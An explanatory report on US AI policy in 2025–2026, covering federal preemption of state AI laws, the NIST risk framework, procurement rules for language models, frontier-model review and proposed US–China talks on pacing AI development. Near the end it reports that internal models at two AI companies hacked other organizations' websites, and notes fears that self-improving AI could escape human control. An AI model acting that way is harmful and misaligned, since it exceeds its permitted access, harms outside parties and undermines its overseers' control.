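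The first real test of federal pressure came in Colorado, where Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block the state's AI Act, according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026). Two weeks later, the Justice Department joined the case, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. A court ordered a halt to enforcement within days. On 14 May, before any court had ruled on the merits, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

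Jung called this the task force's first win. The administration got the result it wanted without a ruling that federal law overrides state law. However, Polis, a Democrat, had been urging lawmakers to revise or delay the act since before the task force existed, so the lawsuits may only have sped up a retreat that had already begun.

The administration also turned to Congress. On 20 March 2026 the White House published legislative recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026), which welcomed the recommendations, described a consensus since the moratorium fight that preemption should come only with a national framework. CAP had asked for that pairing in 2025. There was still disagreement over how much protection the framework had to contain, and EPIC called the White House's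 version "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

CAP held an online event on 29 April with labor, civil rights and consumer groups. The title of CAP's announcement, *Preemption of State AI Laws Is Not the Path Forward*, is blunter than Alvarez's report, which had allowed for narrow preemption. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Threaten Worker Safety* (2026), speakers feared that a national standard would limit protections when it should set a minimum. Crystal Weise of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute wanted guardrails at the federal, state and local levels. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights cited a poll in which 71 percent of Americans saw AI as a threat to jobs. Polls like that show support for regulation, but they don't establish which level of government should regulate.

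On 4 June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a bipartisan draft of a national AI framework that would preempt state laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In August, an opinion piece in Fortune, *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), warned that the dispute over preemption could prevent any federal AI legislation from passing.

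Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act is more limited than anything the administration has tried. It would stop states from putting new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, hire outside auditors, or report incidents. States would keep their general laws, their protections for minors, and their rules for businesses and people who use AI. On 19 November Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Alvarez had proposed nearly the same thing a year earlier.

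Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) noted that no federal statute had overridden state AI laws by the end of November. The Federal Trade Commission was still pursuing a policy statement, proposed in July, under which laws like Colorado's are "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no such authority, and no court has yet decided the question.

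Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is now possible. If Congress sets a minimum standard that states may exceed, it will be difficult to decide whether some state laws are "more protective" than the federal one, for example when a state requires stricter audits but less disclosure.

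## Civil rights and safety in the plan

When a state drops an AI law, people lose less if federal law already protects them well. The AI Action Plan would remove some federal guidance on discrimination but leave the underlying statutes unchanged. On safety, it proposes a good deal of testing and research but no new duties for the companies that build AI models.

### The NIST framework and a hiring tool

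The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards within the Commerce Department, released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Its use is voluntary, according to the agency's page on the document, *AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework divides risk management into four parts. An organization assigns responsibility ("govern"), works out whom a system could affect ("map"), tests the system ("measure"), and acts on the results ("manage").

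The White House wants NIST to delete the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). CSET noted that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation, although NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI does. The framework does refer to DEI, for example in an item that recommends prioritizing workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in managing AI risks.

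Suppose a company uses software to decide which job applicants to interview. Of 200 men and 200 women who apply, the software selects 100 men and 60 women. If the company had followed the framework, it would have considered in advance which groups the software might harm, with advice from people of different backgrounds and professions. It would have tested for bias, recorded the results, and then decided whether to fix the software, limit its use or drop it.

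The effect of the deletions on this company depends on how NIST interprets "references". A light edit would remove the item about the workforce and leave the bias test in place. A heavier edit could also remove the passages on fairness, because the framework describes fairness as including concerns for "equality and equity". In that case, the company could follow the revised framework fully and never discover the gap between men and women.

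Its legal duties would be the same after either edit. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits intentional discrimination in employment, as well as practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group, unless the employer can show they are job-related and necessary. In the example, women pass at 60 percent of the men's rate, below the 80 percent that federal guidelines adopted in 1978 as a rough warning sign. AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal* lists Title VII among the laws that still apply to AI systems, along with statutes on disability, age, credit reporting and lending.

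These laws are hard to use because a rejected applicant can't see how pass rates differ between groups, and an employer that never tested its software has no results to hand over in a lawsuit. In April 2025 Trump also ordered agencies to give low priority to cases about unintentional discrimination, which leaves more enforcement to private plaintiffs. The framework's main value was that it prompted companies to look for bias before anyone sued. It also had some indirect legal force, since Colorado's original AI Act offered a defense to companies that followed the framework.

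Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology saw no reason to weaken the framework by removing "some of the real risks that AI poses". His objection is sound, but NIST has been slow to make the change. In August 2026, more than a year after the plan, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) still carried a notice that a revision was in progress.

### Which language models the government may buy

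"Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" (Federal Register, 2025) allows agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means it does not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

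Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, argued that people will not adopt AI unless it reflects "truth and objectivity" (Nextgov, *White House unveils AI action plan targeting regulation and ‘ideological bias’*, 2025). The order gives examples, including a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Founding Fathers. Google's Gemini model did produce pictures like these, and in February 2024 Google admitted the mistake and stopped the model from generating images of people.

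The truth-seeking principle is hard to fault, because a government that buys software is entitled to want accurate answers. The neutrality principle is less neutral than its name suggests, because DEI is the only ideology the order singles out. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, accused Republicans of ignoring slant to the right. He cited a statement by xAI's chatbot, Grok, that the company had "tried to train me to appeal to the right". A chatbot's account of its own training is poor evidence, but a deliberate slant to the right would also violate the neutrality principle.

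The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, both objected in July 2025, but to different things. The ACLU was concerned about people harmed by biased or faulty software, and thought the plan would hurt the communities most at risk of algorithmic discrimination. It objected mainly to the pressure on state laws that protect people in employment, education, health care and policing.

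Kit Walsh, who directs the EFF's legal work on AI, objected in a statement that Iyer collected. She argued that the First Amendment protects developers' choices about what their models express and users' right to receive information. She accepted that the government may choose what it buys for itself, but said it may not use its contracts to punish a company for offering other customers a model with different views. This argument is strong against an agency that tries to control a company's public products, but weaker against the order, which concerns the models that agencies buy.

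The order could be hard to apply to hiring tools. Suppose an agency buys a language model to summarize job applications, and the vendor has adjusted it because it described women's experience less favorably than men's. The order's definition of DEI includes manipulating how models represent race or sex, which might seem to cover the adjustment. But the definition also includes discrimination by race or sex, which the adjustment was meant to remove. Brookings asked what a ban on DEI in AI would mean in practice, and reasoned that it surely could not require algorithms to favor discrimination. That reading is sensible, but a cautious vendor might still avoid the adjustment.

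On 11 December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to carry out the order. Agencies must put the two principles into their contracts for language models and had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Vendors supply documents such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of how they built and tested the model. Under the order, the budget office had to avoid being too prescriptive and let vendors comply through disclosure. These requirements are much milder than the "Ministry of AI Truth" that Jain had warned of, although a vendor that breaches the terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model.

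CAP's closest statement on the order came more than a year later, on 6 August 2026. Conner (2026), in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, cited the order as one sign that officials want to control what AI models express. He feared that the administration might secretly demand "unconstitutional content directives" before it let a company release a model. He presented this as easy to imagine but did not claim it had happened. His concern is much closer to the EFF's than to the ACLU's. CAP's closest statement on discrimination itself is its June 2025 warning about the moratorium on state laws, which followed its support for an AI Bill of Rights.

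### Safety measures without duties for developers

In the plan, which AGORA reproduces, the White House concedes that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that this makes them hard to use where lives are at stake. It recommends several measures in response:

- **Model testing.** CAISI would work with developers to test frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological weapons.
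- **Interpretability.** The Pentagon's advanced research agency, DARPA, would lead a research program that also covers keeping models under control and making them harder to attack.
- **Evaluation methods.** NIST would write guidelines for agencies that test AI systems, and CAISI would bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods.
- **Biosecurity.** Institutions that receive federal research money would have to use suppliers of synthetic DNA that screen orders and verify customers.
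- **Incident response.** NIST would work with industry on standards for handling AI failures. A new center would share information about AI threats with the operators of critical infrastructure.

The biosecurity measure is the toughest of these because the White House wants it enforced, not left to suppliers' own assurances. But it applies to laboratories and their suppliers, not to AI developers. The plan would not require developers to test a model before release, publish a safety policy, report a serious failure, or hold back a model that tested badly.

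Several experts on AI risk still liked this part of the plan. The Institute for Law & AI praised its work on interpretability, standards and evaluation. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that advocates AI safeguards, described the plan as "increasing oversight of AI systems" without hard rules. He thought it would help the government understand the big risks of frontier models, but worried about the pressure on state safeguards.

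The Center for American Progress's closest criticism is its November 2025 complaint that the country lacked "an adequate federal framework". This is compatible with Carson's verdict, because the government could learn a great deal from testing models and still have no clear authority to stop a company from releasing a dangerous one.

The administration has carried out some of these measures. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit the plan. But *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the center-left think tank Third Way, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and describes that as too little to assess models systematically. It calls for Congress to make testing mandatory.

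Work on incident response has moved slowly. NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants in May 2026 and published the findings in November, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). It still listed updating its guidelines as future work. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that Trump ordered agencies on 29 September to use in place of "artificial intelligence".

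By August 2026, Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), had warned that without outside assurance, frontier safety would rest on "developer-made promises". It also proposed that developers report confidentially to the government each quarter on how far they had automated their own AI research, and report any major change within four business days.

### The 2026 framework for frontier models

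In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The White House prepared an executive order in response, but Trump postponed the signing because he worried it could weaken America's technological lead. Fortune (2026) reported that he signed an order less than two weeks later, on 2 June.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified benchmarks. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before release, with protection for its trade secrets. The order states that nothing in its section on the framework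 authorizes mandatory licensing.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos and on Fable, another Anthropic model, and the public lost access to both for weeks. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said it was doing so at the government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news", because the company had planned a general release. According to an Axios report that Conner cites, the administration approved the broad launch on 8 July.

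The framework was ready in early August. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House went through a draft with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August but had no plans to publish it. Coleman (2026) described the result of these months as an "ad-hoc review regime" in *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*.

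In an article published two days after the meeting, Conner called the framework "voluntary" in name only. He argued that no single step amounted to licensing, but that together the steps let the administration set the standards for a model, choose who gets it early, and decide when the public may have it. A company can decline to take part, but it has seen what happened to Anthropic.

The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, described the framework as soft law, with no legally enforceable punishment for a company that ignores it. That is true of the framework alone, but the government can still use export controls, and companies have to consider them when deciding whether to cooperate. Conner's evidence that OpenAI gave in to this threat is circumstantial. He is "certain" that OpenAI took note of Anthropic's treatment, but it might also have agreed because it shared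 the government's concerns or wanted its goodwill. Altman's obvious disappointment makes Conner's explanation more plausible.

The secrecy is easier to criticize because, without published rules, outsiders cannot tell whether the administration treats competing companies alike. Conner imagined officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. He had no evidence of such a plan, but nobody outside the process could rule it out.

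This is consistent with CAP's complaint in 2025 that the federal government was doing too little, because both times CAP wanted Congress to write public rules. Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model, and even that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to grant that power for limited periods, with mandatory disclosure, court review, and a way for Congress to overrule the president.

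Conner's current position is harder to reconcile with his position in 2023, when he urged Biden to act by executive order. He now points out that Biden's order had only two main kinds of rules for AI and cloud companies, both small compared with Trump's program. A more important difference is that Biden published his requirements, so companies and critics could read and challenge them.

The administration has changed its position much more than CAP has. In the plan, the White House wrote that whether and how to release an open or closed model was "fundamentally up to the developer". Less than a year later, it asked OpenAI to delay a launch.

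### Talks with China on the pace of development

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their internal models had hacked other organizations' websites. Both paused training their new models, then largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried that AI systems that help build their successors could improve faster than people can understand or control them.

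CAP took up the idea on 10 September, before planned talks between American and Chinese officials. Conner, Murphy and Fritz (2026), in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, proposed that the two governments work toward five results:

1. an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns;
2. a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing development;
3. a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting;
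4. a joint declaration that research on aligning and controlling AI models should be public;
5. a joint statement from Trump and President Xi Jinping.

The United States had reportedly suggested asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information about cyberattacks. Conner and colleagues considered this insufficient after the July incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was to lead the American side, had already rejected a pause, arguing that China would not join one. CAP answered that the talks could test that assumption and that neither government had to trust the other. An out-of-control AI system could threaten the Communist Party's rule, so China's leaders have their own reasons to discuss the risk.

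The proposal is modest, since none of the five steps would slow any training run. That is reasonable for a first meeting, because the two sides must agree on what they are trying to prevent before they can agree on limits. It also fits CAP's view in 2023, when it declined to support a pause, partly because governments had no plan for using the time.

CAP's case for publishing safety research is less convincing. CAP argues that better methods of control give no company or country a lasting competitive advantage, and that the United States might sometimes benefit from publishing even if China did not. The second point is good, because a badly controlled Chinese model could harm Americans too. But a model that reliably follows instructions is also a better product, so companies have a commercial reason to keep some of these methods secret.
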